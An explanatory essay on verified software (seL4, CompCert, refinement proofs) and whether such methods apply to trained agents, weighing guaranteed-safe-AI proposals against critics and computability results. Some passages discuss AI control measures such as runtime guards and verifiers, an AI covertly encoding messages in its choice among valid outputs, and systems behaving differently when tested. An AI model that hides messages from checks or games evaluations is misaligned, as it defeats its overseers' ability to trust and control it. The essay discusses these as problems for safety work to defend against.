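# Can verified-software methods be applied to learning agents?

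## What is a verified software stack, and what does its proof establish?

A verified software stack is a set of software layers, such as an operating system kernel, a compiler and an application, whose correctness proofs combine into one theorem. The theorem shows that the program running on the machine meets a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of how the system may behave. As long as its assumptions hold, the theorem covers every input, including those that nobody thought to test.

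Two well-known examples of verified software are seL4, an operating system kernel from Sydney, and CompCert, a C compiler from the French research institute INRIA. People designed and wrote both programs with a proof in mind. Whether the same method can work for an agent whose behaviour comes from training depends on what the method required of those programs and the people who wrote them.

Such proofs are too long to check by eye. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports about 200,000 lines of proof for its kernel. People write these proofs in a formal language with the help of a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. The seL4 proof uses the prover Isabelle/HOL, in which only a small core decides whether a step is valid. Isabelle can also export a proof for a separate, simpler checker. Someone who relies on the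 result has to trust that core and understand what the theorem states, but doesn't have to read the proof.

### Refinement and simulation

The relation that holds the layers together is refinement. A concrete description C refines an abstract description A if every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of A:

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(A)

A behaviour is a whole run of the system, recorded as the sequence of states that a user could observe. The code's behaviours are included in the specification's, but the reverse need not hold, because the specification may leave open choices that the code settles. For example, in a system with at least one waiting task, the specification might hold the waiting tasks in a set W, while the code holds them in a list Q.

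    Specification:   remove any one task from W and run it

    Code:            t = Q[0];
                     delete Q[0];
                     run(t);

If tasks a and b are waiting, the specification allows two runs, a then b or b then a. Code that starts with the list [b, a] produces only b then a, so it refines the specification.

To prove this for every possible list, one uses forward simulation. Choose a relation R between abstract states and concrete states, and show the following:

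if R(a, c) holds and c can step to c′, then a can step to some a′ such that R(a′, c′) holds.

In the example, let R(W, Q) mean that Q lists exactly the members of W. Suppose R holds and the code takes t, the head of Q. Then t is in W, so the specification may pick t too. Afterwards neither W nor Q contains t, and R holds again. If R also holds at the start, the same argument applies to every step, so each run of the code has a matching run of the specification.

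That argument fails if Q contains t twice, because one copy would survive the deletion while W no longer contained t, and the code would run the task a second time. The proof therefore needs the invariant that no task appears twice in Q. An invariant is a property that holds in every state the system can reach, so someone also has to show that all other code that modifies Q preserves it. In a real kernel, most of the work goes into invariants. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them for seL4, and in the proof linking the abstract specification to the more detailed one, they spent about 80% of their effort on invariants and 20% on matching steps between the two.

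Refinement is transitive: if the binary refines the C code and the C code refines a specification, then the binary refines the specification. A series of refinement proofs linked in this way is called a refinement chain.

### The layers of seL4

A kernel runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which its designers kept small by moving device drivers and most services into ordinary programs. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and a proof that year showed that the C code follows an abstract specification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a longer chain of proofs, which also connects the specification to security properties and the C code to the binary. seL4 has also flown on an unmanned helicopter in the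 US research programme HACMS.

The top-level properties are ones a system designer would recognise. Integrity means a program cannot change data without authority. Authority confinement means a program cannot acquire more authority than a stated policy grants it. Confidentiality means a program cannot learn what it has no right to read.

The abstract specification comes below these and describes what each system call does, but not how. It deliberately leaves scheduling loose, so the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run or the idle thread, which does nothing. Taken alone, that rule would allow a kernel that always idled. Refinement would not expose the fault, because idling is allowed.

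The executable specification settles such choices by fixing a priority scheme with round-robin turns and describing the queues used to find a thread quickly. The team translated it automatically from a prototype written in the programming language Haskell. They could run the prototype on simulated hardware before any proof existed.

Programmers then rewrote the prototype by hand in C, for speed. The C follows the executable specification closely but not exactly. In *Mind the Gap*, Winwood, Klein and colleagues show a function that moves an entry from one table slot to another. In the specification, every pointer update first checks that the pointer is not null. The C version omits this check for the source and destination slots, so the proof has to establish that neither pointer can be null there.

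The lowest layer is the binary, the string of numbers that the processor loads. A separate mathematical model of the ARM processor defines what those numbers mean.

The correctness proof makes no assumptions about the programs that run on top of the kernel. In the model, a user program may change any memory it can reach, in any way, at each step. This includes everything a real program could do and more, so the theorem covers benign, buggy and malicious programs.

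Together, the proofs imply that the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer, finishes every system call, and resists attacks that pass it malformed arguments. They also reduce the work needed to prove further properties. Integrity and authority confinement concern what happens in a single run, so the team could prove them on the abstract specification, and by refinement they also hold for the code. This took 7.4 person-months, which Klein and colleagues estimate is at most a tenth of the effort a direct proof on the C code would have taken.

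Confidentiality was harder because it compares pairs of runs: if two runs differ only in a secret, an outsider should notice no difference between them. Suppose a specification lets the scheduler pick any thread, and the code picks according to a secret bit. The specification allows every run of the code, so refinement holds, yet an observer could infer the secret from the order in which the threads run. Before the confidentiality result would carry down to the code, the team had to remove the open choices that users could observe from the abstract specification and then repair the earlier proofs, which took 18.5 person-months in total.

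### What the proof cost and what it assumes

The 2014 figures from Klein and colleagues break down as follows. Some are rough estimates.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, prototype and C code of the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
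| Security properties | 4.1 |
| Proof from C to binary | 2 |

The proof that seL4's C code is correct took 20.5 person-years, about nine times the effort of building the kernel. Eleven of those person-years went into proofs specific to seL4. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six person-years, since the tools now existed. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, for about 10,000 lines of code. People constructed these proofs by hand, before AI systems began to reduce the effort required.

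Changes can also take a lot of work. Local optimisations needed little new proof, but just after finishing the first refinement proof, the team added single-use access rights. This changed less than 5% of the code but broke so many invariants that repairs took about a person-year.

The team found 16 defects in the kernel's C code through early use, before verification began in earnest, and 144 more during verification. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, because the earlier proof about the design had already exposed the deeper mistakes. Many of the small errors could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

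Everything that a proof takes for granted is its trusted base. For seL4 in 2014 it consisted of:

- the hardware, which must behave as the processor model describes;
- the hand-written assembly code, and the operations that manage the processor's caches;
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up;
- the tool that compares the C with the binary, and the automatic solvers it calls;
- the core of the theorem prover;
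- the specification and the security properties, as statements of what people want.

Confidentiality needs further assumptions about the hardware. In 2009 the list had also included the compiler.

Such assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. On one development board, the team saw frequent interrupts from sources that the kernel had switched off. This was impossible in their model, so the code that handled these interrupts appeared safe to delete. The team fixed this by changing the model to match the faulty board. No theorem about the kernel could have revealed the mismatch, because every theorem assumed the model was correct.

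No proof can establish the last item on the list, that the specification captures what its users need, since, as Klein and colleagues write, the idea of "the right system" is not a formal one. Engineers can reduce the other items with more proof, as the team had already done for the compiler. Proving security properties of the specification adds evidence, but someone still has to read it and judge whether it meets users' needs. The abstract specification leaves less room for mistakes because it is about a third the size of the C code in the same notation.

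### Two ways to deal with a compiler

A proof about C code says little about the running program if the compiler may introduce errors. One solution is to verify the compiler. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes how his group did this with CompCert. Write S for a source program and C for the compiled code. The property that the compiler should preserve is again an inclusion of behaviours:

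if S never goes wrong, then every behaviour of C is a behaviour of S.

"Going wrong" means performing an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. The compiler theorem states that this property holds for every source program S that the compiler translates into code C. The group proved it once, so anyone who compiles a program gets the guarantee without further proof. CompCert works in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, and the proofs of the passes compose as those of seL4's layers do. In the version Leroy describes, the proof did not cover the parser at the start or the assembler and linker at the end. The theorem also allows the compiler to report an error and stop. A compiler that rejected every program would therefore satisfy it, so ordinary testing is still needed to check that the compiler is useful.

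The alternative, translation validation, is to run an untrusted compiler and then check its output for each program. The check may fail on a correct translation, because no procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way. Leroy shows that if the checker is verified, a successful check gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. His group used this method for some of CompCert's optimisations, where checking a result was easier than verifying the code that produced it.

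The seL4 team tried CompCert first. It compiled the kernel with only minor changes to the code, but the kernel then crashed because the team's linker scripts relied on behavior of GCC, the usual compiler, that the C standard does not guarantee. A deeper problem was that kernel programmers deliberately break the C standard, for example by treating integers as memory addresses, and the team understood CompCert's theorem to apply only to code that follows the standard. Spinale (2025), in *A Deep Dive into seL4’s Binary Verification Story*, adds that CompCert produces slower code than GCC and that its proof uses a different logic from seL4's. The seL4 and CompCert theorems, though both correct, would not have combined into one.

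So the team compiled with GCC and checked the result. As Spinale explains, one tool translates each C function into a graph of simple operations, and another lifts the matching machine code into the same graph language. The claim for each pair is that equivalent inputs lead to equivalent outputs. The checker gives an automatic solver the assumption that the inputs match, the facts about both function bodies, and the statement that the outputs differ. If the solver finds that these cannot all be true, the pair passes. When one function calls another, the checker assumes the claim for the called function's pair and proves it separately. Loops of unknown length need a proof by induction, so a search program looks for a relation between the C loop and its machine-code counterpart. A separate phase checks whatever the search finds, so nobody has to trust the search itself.

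With GCC 4.5.1 at a moderate optimisation setting, this covered all the functions in the original C proof except the hardware routines, which had always been assumed correct. At the more aggressive setting that developers normally use, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. This gap illustrates the approach's weakness, since a better optimiser produces code that is harder to match with its source. The link also has to be maintained as the software changes. According to Spinale, the tool had not yet been updated for changes in seL4 and GCC, and in September 2025 he had finished the checking phase of his rewrite but was still working on the search phase.

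### Specifications that other proofs can use

Proofs can be combined only where their specifications match, as the trouble with CompCert and the late repair needed for confidentiality both show. *The Science of Deep Specification* (Appel, Beringer and colleagues, 2017) proposes routinely building large verified systems from smaller verified parts. It calls for the specifications between those parts to be "deep", which means rich, two-sided, formal and live.

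A rich specification describes complex behaviour in detail. A guarantee that a program never crashes is useful but not rich. A two-sided specification connects both to the code that implements it and to the clients that depend on it. A formal specification uses a mathematical notation with a clear meaning, so that tools can process it. Machine-checkable proofs tie a live specification to the actual code, so that the two cannot drift apart unnoticed. An abstract for the SPLASH conference (2016) also accepts random testing against the specification as a way to keep it live. This weakens the requirement significantly, because random tests check only a sample of the behaviours that refinement covers.

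A toy compiler in slides by Pierce (2018) shows why a rich specification is not enough on its own. The compiler turns arithmetic expressions into instructions for a simple machine. Its specification, written in English, is that the instructions for a product should multiply the results of the two subexpressions. Pierce labels this specification rich but neither formal nor live. It is correct and detailed, but nothing connects it to the code, which compiles the first subexpression twice and ignores the second. As a result, 10 × 4 + 2 comes out as 102.

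The seL4 specification of 2009 shows that a specification can support a complete proof and still be the wrong one for the next layer up. By these standards it was rich, formal and live, but less two-sided. It had been used only to prove the kernel correct, and the choices it left open became a problem when the confidentiality proof had to rely on it too.

### Weights, training and policies

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than written code. Usually it is a neural network, a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine what it computes, and large networks have billions of them. Training starts from largely arbitrary weights and adjusts them in many small steps to improve a score, such as accuracy on examples or the reward that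 an agent collects. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, and in a trained agent the weights determine that rule. The network's arithmetic is as exact as C code, so one can state theorems about it, but the seL4 kernel was developed in a different way. In an interview with ETAPS, a European software conference, the CompCert researcher Sandrine Blazy describes the method as writing a specification first and then proving that the software satisfies it. The seL4 team could do this because they knew what each system call was for. Programmers then wrote the C to meet a detailed design, and most functions had a counterpart in each specification, so the team could prove the match one pair at a time. When the proof got stuck, they could rewrite the code, and they made 54 changes to the C for that reason alone. In training, engineers choose the data, the shape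 of the network and the score, and an optimisation procedure sets the weights. Nobody writes individual weights to meet parts of a design, so a proof about the finished network has no ready-made pairs to work through.

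## What do supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI claim?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems whose safety rests on a proof or a proven bound as well as on tests. Supporters of the central proposal want to prove claims about the effects of a system's actions, however those actions were produced. This doesn't require matching a network's weights to a design piece by piece.

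In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published *Provably Safe Systems*, subtitled "The Only Path to Controllable AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.) They want AI systems and the hardware they run on to come with proofs that they meet stated requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) places this and several related proposals in one framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

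Supporters of guaranteed safe AI start from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A tester can miss a failure that an attacker later finds, and a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. For AI that could do serious damage, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to have to show that it is safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must.

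### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose a trained network controls the heater in a water tank and switches it on or off once a minute. A guarantee of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe would need three components:

- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable: the water never gets hotter than 50 °C;
- a world model, which describes how the network's outputs affect the environment: with the heater on, the water warms by between 0 and 2 degrees a minute, and with the heater off it does not warm at all;
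- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The world model is needed because the specification is about the water. A rule about outputs alone, such as "never choose *on* twice in a row", would need no model of the tank, but people mostly care about outcomes.

This model only sets limits on the temperature, without predicting an exact value or giving odds. If the real heater never adds more than 2 degrees a minute, the model is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything the real tank can do and possibly more, so whatever is safe in the model is safe in the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people the same way. The model would list a range of things a person might do, and the verifier would have to cover all of them.

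In general, the verifier tries to establish a bound δ such that

P(the specification fails, according to the world model) ≤ δ

An ordinary proof of correctness is the case δ = 0. Even then, an error in the model can undermine the result. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a simple bound. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A perfect proof over 1,000 steps therefore supports only about 37% confidence when ε = 0.001, but 99.9% when ε = 0.000001.

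The paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to get more coverage |
| 4 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states to guide the search |
| 6 | Samples so that it would cover every input if it ran forever |
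| 7 | Combines that eventual coverage with a guided search |
| 8 | Also calculates how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | Gives such a proof in a form short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider only verification levels 8, 9 and 10 strong. A level 7 verifier may run for a year and find nothing, but its user still can't tell how much it has left to find. The seL4 proof fits level 9. It is far too long for level 10, but its length matters little when a small program can check it.

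The paper has similar scales for the other two components. The scale for world models starts at level 0, with no world model. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The scale for safety specifications runs from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything that people might want in every context.

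A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. At level 4 of the specification scale, for example, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks determine what some of its terms refer to. A verifier could prove that a robot never touches anything the network classifies as a person. The proof would be valid, but the classifier would be part of the trusted base, along with the hardware and the proof checker.

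### Three ways to carry the method over

The water tank also shows that "applying verified-software methods to a learning agent" can mean three quite different things.

One approach is to prove the learned agent itself correct. In the tank example, it is enough to prove that the network chooses *off* at every temperature above 48 °C. The argument relies on an invariant of the kind used for seL4. If the water is at 48 °C or below, one more minute of heating can't take it past 50 °C, and if it is above 48 °C, the heater is off. The tank's behavior is easy to verify, but verifying the network's requires reasoning about its weights over every possible input.

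Another approach is to check each output. A small verified program, called a runtime guard, sits between the network and the heater. If the water is at 47 °C and the network outputs *on*, the guard calculates a worst case of 49 °C and allows it. At 49 °C the worst case is 51 °C, so the guard substitutes *off*. This requires no knowledge of the network's weights, and a badly trained network is no more dangerous than a good one, though it may not heat the water enough.

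The remaining option is to replace the network with ordinary code and verify the code. The safety rule for the tank fits on one line, but the code would also have to do the harder task for which the owner presumably trained a network, such as anticipating when people would want hot water.

Supporters differ on whether they mean a proof about the AI or a proof about its output. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues covers both, and their framework allows any method of producing the "core" AI system. If the verifier and world model together establish safety, the guarantee holds even when nobody can interpret the system. This flexibility makes the framework broad, but it helps much more with checking outputs than with proving the agent correct, because a verifier that covers the agent's behaviour on all inputs must still analyse whatever training produced.

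Nora Ammann, one of the paper's 17 authors, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the three components check a powerful AI's outputs before they can affect the world. She compares this to high-security containment. In one design she mentions, a conservative backup controller stands by while an advanced controller runs. The verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still recover, not that the advanced controller is safe in the long run. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over.

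Tegmark and Omohundro are the main supporters of replacing neural networks with verified programs. In their proposal, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, either an AI would write the verified program directly, or people would use automated tools to extract the algorithm a trained network had learned and turn it into code. The deployed system, or at least its key modules, would contain no neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs to extend down to the hardware. Simple components such as sensors, memory and processors would come with proofs that they meet their specifications and reveal tampering, and engineers would combine them into larger systems whose proofs rely on those of the parts. Of the proposals, this is the closest to a verified stack, and its proofs would extend below the level where the seL4 proof stops.

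### Where the critics see gaps

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, offers a useful way to sort out the disagreement. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing library for Python that he estimates a million developers use, and he likes formal verification. His complaint is that some papers claim too much for it. He distinguishes four levels, which in the tank would look like this:

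- properties, the things that should always or never be true: nobody gets scalded;
- the specification, a precise description of what the system does: the water stays at or below 50 °C;
- the implementation, which actually does it: the code or the weights;
- reality: the tank, the pipes and the people who use them.

There is a gap between each level and the next. The main seL4 proof closed the gap between specification and implementation. According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a proof of software correctness can close only that gap, since it gives no assurance that the specification matches the world.

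Hatfield-Dodds objects to each way of applying verified-software methods to learning agents. He argues against proofs about the agent itself on the grounds that a model's weights are intractable to reason about, even when there are only a few billion of them.

He objects that checking effects against a world model moves the problem without solving it, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The seL4 team's faulty development board supports both sides. An explicit model let the team correct the false assumption, but they learned that it was false by watching the board.

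He also criticizes one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, a DNA synthesis machine that must prove its products safe for humans. He says biologists do not know enough to write that specification, and estimates that they would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology to do so. The 2024 paper contains a more modest version, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much more plausible because the specification can list the forbidden pathogens instead of defining harm. But it also guarantees much less, since a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed would pass.

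Hatfield-Dodds supports replacing networks with verified code wherever the code works as well. He doubts that it will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some learned systems would remain and still need to be made safe. He also doesn't think people can avoid the problem by building AI tools instead of agents, because someone can always turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what action to take next and carrying out the answer.

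Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on the gap between formal models and reality. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can model the most worrying threats precisely enough for a proof to establish much about them.

Both sides want more verification of the software around AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and argues that it can secure many vulnerable components, though it can't remove every risk. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one example, Keystone, a project to build verified software for running language models. Keystone is funded by the British research agency ARIA, whose *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* now emphasises AI-enabled formal methods. A language model produces text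 one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the calculation behind each token is an exact mathematical function of the weights and the preceding tokens. The software that runs the model therefore has an unusually clean specification.

A proof against that specification could rule out a bug that mixes up two customers' data. But it would hold for a malicious model as well as a helpful one, because the specification includes the weights and doesn't have to define what they should do. In Hatfield-Dodds's terms, the project closes the gap between specification and implementation for the software, but not the gap between the specification and the properties people want from the model.

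### What kind of guarantee?

Dickson says supporters mostly believe that proofs can "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI in the physical world. He would find their claims far more reasonable if they offered rough estimates of failure rates. Ammann calls this a false choice and replies that guaranteed safe AI comes with no promise of "100% safety". She distinguishes three kinds of proof.

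A boolean proof shows that a statement is true, for example that two subsystems never run at the same time. A proof of a sound bound establishes a limit, for example that there is at most a 1% chance of a component exceeding 15 °C while it operates. A proof of convergence shows that an estimate would settle on a correct bound if the computation ran long enough. After any finite time, the estimate may still be wrong because the calculation may have missed a whole class of failures.

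The 2024 definition explicitly allows probabilistic bounds and converging estimates, which answers the charge that supporters promise certainty. But Ammann places proofs of convergence at levels 6 and 7 of the verifier scale, and according to the paper, strong guarantees start at level 8. The weakest of her three kinds of guarantee is therefore the easiest to obtain, and it would give a regulator only an estimate. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they ask for machines that provably cannot do certain things.

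Critics also expect that any guarantee about the physical world will hold only for a short time. Ammann accepts that this is an open question but argues that short guarantees can be useful. An operator could run a system for a limited time, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ shows part of the benefit. With ε = 0.001, a guarantee over 10 steps loses about 1% to errors in the model, compared with 63% over 1,000 steps. But renewing a 10-step guarantee a hundred times carries the same total risk as one 1,000-step guarantee, unless the operators use the pauses to detect errors and correct the model.

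Another worry is that a highly capable AI might hide information in an output that passes every check. If a task has eight acceptable solutions, the AI can choose among them to send a three-bit message to whoever receives the answer. More solutions allow a longer message. As with the scheduler that could leak a secret, any choice the specification leaves open can carry information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which limits the message to one bit. Few practical tasks have a single right answer, so she also suggests a looser requirement that limits how much information the choice can carry.

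Ammann considers the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety, and for problems that depend on what individual people will do. She expects it to work best where scientists understand the domain well and chaotic effects don't dominate, as in electrical grids and supply chains. She hopes that many narrow applications will add up to broad coverage. Her claim is much narrower than the subtitle of the 2023 paper, and it doesn't cover most of Dickson's examples, which include misinformation from chatbots.

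### Does logic settle the matter in advance?

Some supporters and some critics think a theorem of mathematical logic has already settled the question. Omohundro cites Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem, which he believes guarantees that any true safety property has a proof.

The theorem is about first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Let T be a list of axioms, which here would describe the program, its hardware and its environment, and let φ be the safety property. A model of T, in the logician's sense, is any mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold. The theorem states:

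if φ is true in every model of T, then φ has a finite proof from T.

If φ has no proof, then the system is unsafe in some situation consistent with every assumption. An engineer can then look for a missing assumption or change the design.

But φ can be true of the actual system without being true in every model of T. For example, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, known as Peano arithmetic, also have models that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. If a program would do something unsafe only after finishing a certain search, and the search never ends, the program is safe. But in one of these other models the search may end after one of the extra numbers of steps, and in that case the axioms can't prove that the program is safe.

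Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem shows that cases like this are unavoidable. Any consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, and that a program could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. This does not conflict with the completeness theorem, because "complete" has two meanings. The rules of first-order logic derive everything that follows from the axioms, but the axioms do not settle every question about numbers. The completeness theorem also does not limit how long a proof may be, provide a quick way to find one, or establish whether T describes the real hardware. It supports Omohundro's position much less than he claims.

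The argument on the other side comes from computability theory. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent machine. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains the reasoning. Imagine a procedure that could take any program and decide correctly whether it ever does something unsafe. Now take a harmless program, `candidate`, and put it inside this one:

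    run(candidate)
    do_something_unsafe()

The combined program is unsafe exactly when `candidate` eventually stops. The imagined procedure could therefore decide for every program whether it stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

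Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but it still allows proofs about a given program, just as people can prove Pythagoras' theorem without a method for settling every mathematical statement. CSER points to the verification of operating systems as a counterexample to the pessimistic reading. In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro similarly says of his approach with Tegmark that the halting problem does not matter to people who design their systems to be verifiable. He is right about this, because programmers can choose code that they can prove things about.

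Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs, so guaranteeing its safety would require guaranteeing the safety of those programs. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That would be a real limitation today, because AI agents routinely write and run programs.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a system in which an AI submits programs and a gatekeeper decides which ones may run. Each approval must come with a certificate, a piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no such system can approve all the safe programs and no unsafe ones. If one existed, it could be used to decide whether any given program stops, which is known to be impossible in general. To do this, you would build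 a combined program that runs the given program and then does something forbidden, so that it is safe exactly when the given program never stops. You would then run the given program while searching for a certificate that the combined program is safe, and one of the two would eventually succeed. Proving a violation is easier, because a record of the program doing the forbidden thing is conclusive.

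He proves that two other rules are harder still. If the rule is that a program's output must never depend on a secret, or that it must eventually answer every request, no system of certificates can cover exactly the programs that comply, or exactly those that don't. Yet the seL4 team proved properties of all three kinds for their kernel: integrity, confidentiality and the guarantee that every system call finishes. His proof rules out a method that recognises every program with such a property, but the team had to verify only one program, which they had designed themselves.

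A gatekeeper can also avoid the impossibility by refusing any program that lacks a certificate, but it will then refuse some safe programs, much as translation validation sometimes rejects a correct translation. Pérez-Acle shows that no gatekeeper can avoid this entirely, since any sound set of rules n bits long fails to certify some safe program of about n bits. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, however, he found that the problem came from programs built to cause it and was not typical. This is more encouraging for a gatekeeper checking an ordinary AI than for one checking an AI that tries to confuse it, though even then the refusals err on the side of safety. A time limit makes every question decidable, but on some programs an always-correct checker has to run for nearly the whole limit.

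Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches the broader conclusion that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety. Much of his argument concerns a universal verifier, and he accepts that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment. His stronger point is a proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether a self-modifying system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

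This matters for an agent that continues to learn, because a proof about its old weights does not cover its new ones. But the theorem again concerns arbitrary systems and arbitrary changes. Developers could build a system that accepts only changes that come with a proof of safety, and it would stay safe as long as the proofs and their assumptions held. Gumbau Mezquita counts measures like this as sacrifices, because they restrict how the system can change, slow it down or weaken the guarantee. He is right that keeping a changing system verified requires sacrifices, as even the seL4 team found when a small change to their code broke many of their invariants, but that does not make it impossible.

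A network with fixed weights is in one respect easier to analyse than an arbitrary program. It stops after a limited number of arithmetic operations and has a finite number of possible inputs, so one could in principle answer any question about its outputs by trying every input. But there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades. The seL4 kernel also has too many possible states to list, and the seL4 team avoided listing them by using invariants and a structure that they had designed. Researchers have to study trained networks to find out whether they contain any structure that could serve the same purpose.

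## Can trained weights be given a specification, or be derived from one?

Structure inside a network can help prove that the network meets a specification, but only if there is a specification. The people who verified seL4 and CompCert could state what they wanted the software to do, whereas engineers often train a network because they can't state what it should do.

A program that looks for pedestrians in a camera image takes a grid of numbers and outputs "yes" or "no". A specification would have to define, in terms of those numbers, which grids show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to do that. The definition would have to include a child in a costume and a man half behind a van, but exclude a statue. People see the difference at once but can't write down the rule they use. They can label examples, though, so engineers collect many labelled images and train a network to reproduce the labels.

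Labels give the right answer only for the images they are attached to. A network that had memorised those images and answered "no" to every other image would match the labels perfectly. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask how one could specify a module that tells humans from other objects, and suspect that for some tasks nobody can write a specification.

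Ordinary software can also lack a clean specification. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, argues that compilers and microkernels belong to a small and unrepresentative group of systems that have one. Web browsers and the PDF format do not. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, and the result neither matched what real PDF readers do nor settled what they should do. One reason is that every reader repairs faulty files in its own way, so two readers may interpret the same file differently. Verification needs a specification to check the system against, and the article suggests that once a good one exists, the remaining work is expensive but feasible.

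### Full specifications and partial properties

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, survey what people can write down for a network f. The general form is the same as for an ordinary function, with a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the result:

for every x: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))

In a full functional specification, Q accepts only right answers. For a network that sorts lists, Q(x, y) would require y to contain the same numbers as x in ascending order. For the pedestrian detector, Q would have to require y to be "yes" exactly when x shows a pedestrian, which puts the undefined word "pedestrian" back into the formula.

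A partial property rules out some wrong answers and leaves the rest open. Common examples are:

- output range: for every x in a region R, a ≤ f(x) ≤ b;
- monotonicity: for all x₁ and x₂, if x₁ ≤ x₂, then f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂);
- local robustness at x: for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ, then label(x′) = label(x).

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single input number, so a locally robust network gives an image the same label when every pixel changes by at most δ. A network that decides on loans should be monotonic in income. If two applicants differ only in income, it shouldn't approve the poorer one and refuse the richer one.

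Monotonicity and robustness don't specify the right answer, so a pedestrian detector that always answers "no" satisfies both. Requiring robustness around every possible image would rule out every detector except one that gives all images the same answer. Someone could turn a picture of an empty street into a picture of a pedestrian through a series of images, each within δ of the one before. If the label can't change at any step, it is the same at both ends. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a research survey, makes the same point about networks that classify inputs. It recommends giving up on complete specifications for such models and writing down conditions that any correct model must meet.

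*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second trained network to supply the missing definition. For example, a specification can require a driving network f to slow down whenever a network g, trained to recognise stop signs, detects one. A regulator or testing body could publish g as a reference. This makes the property formal, but it adds g to the trusted base.

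### The ACAS Xu networks

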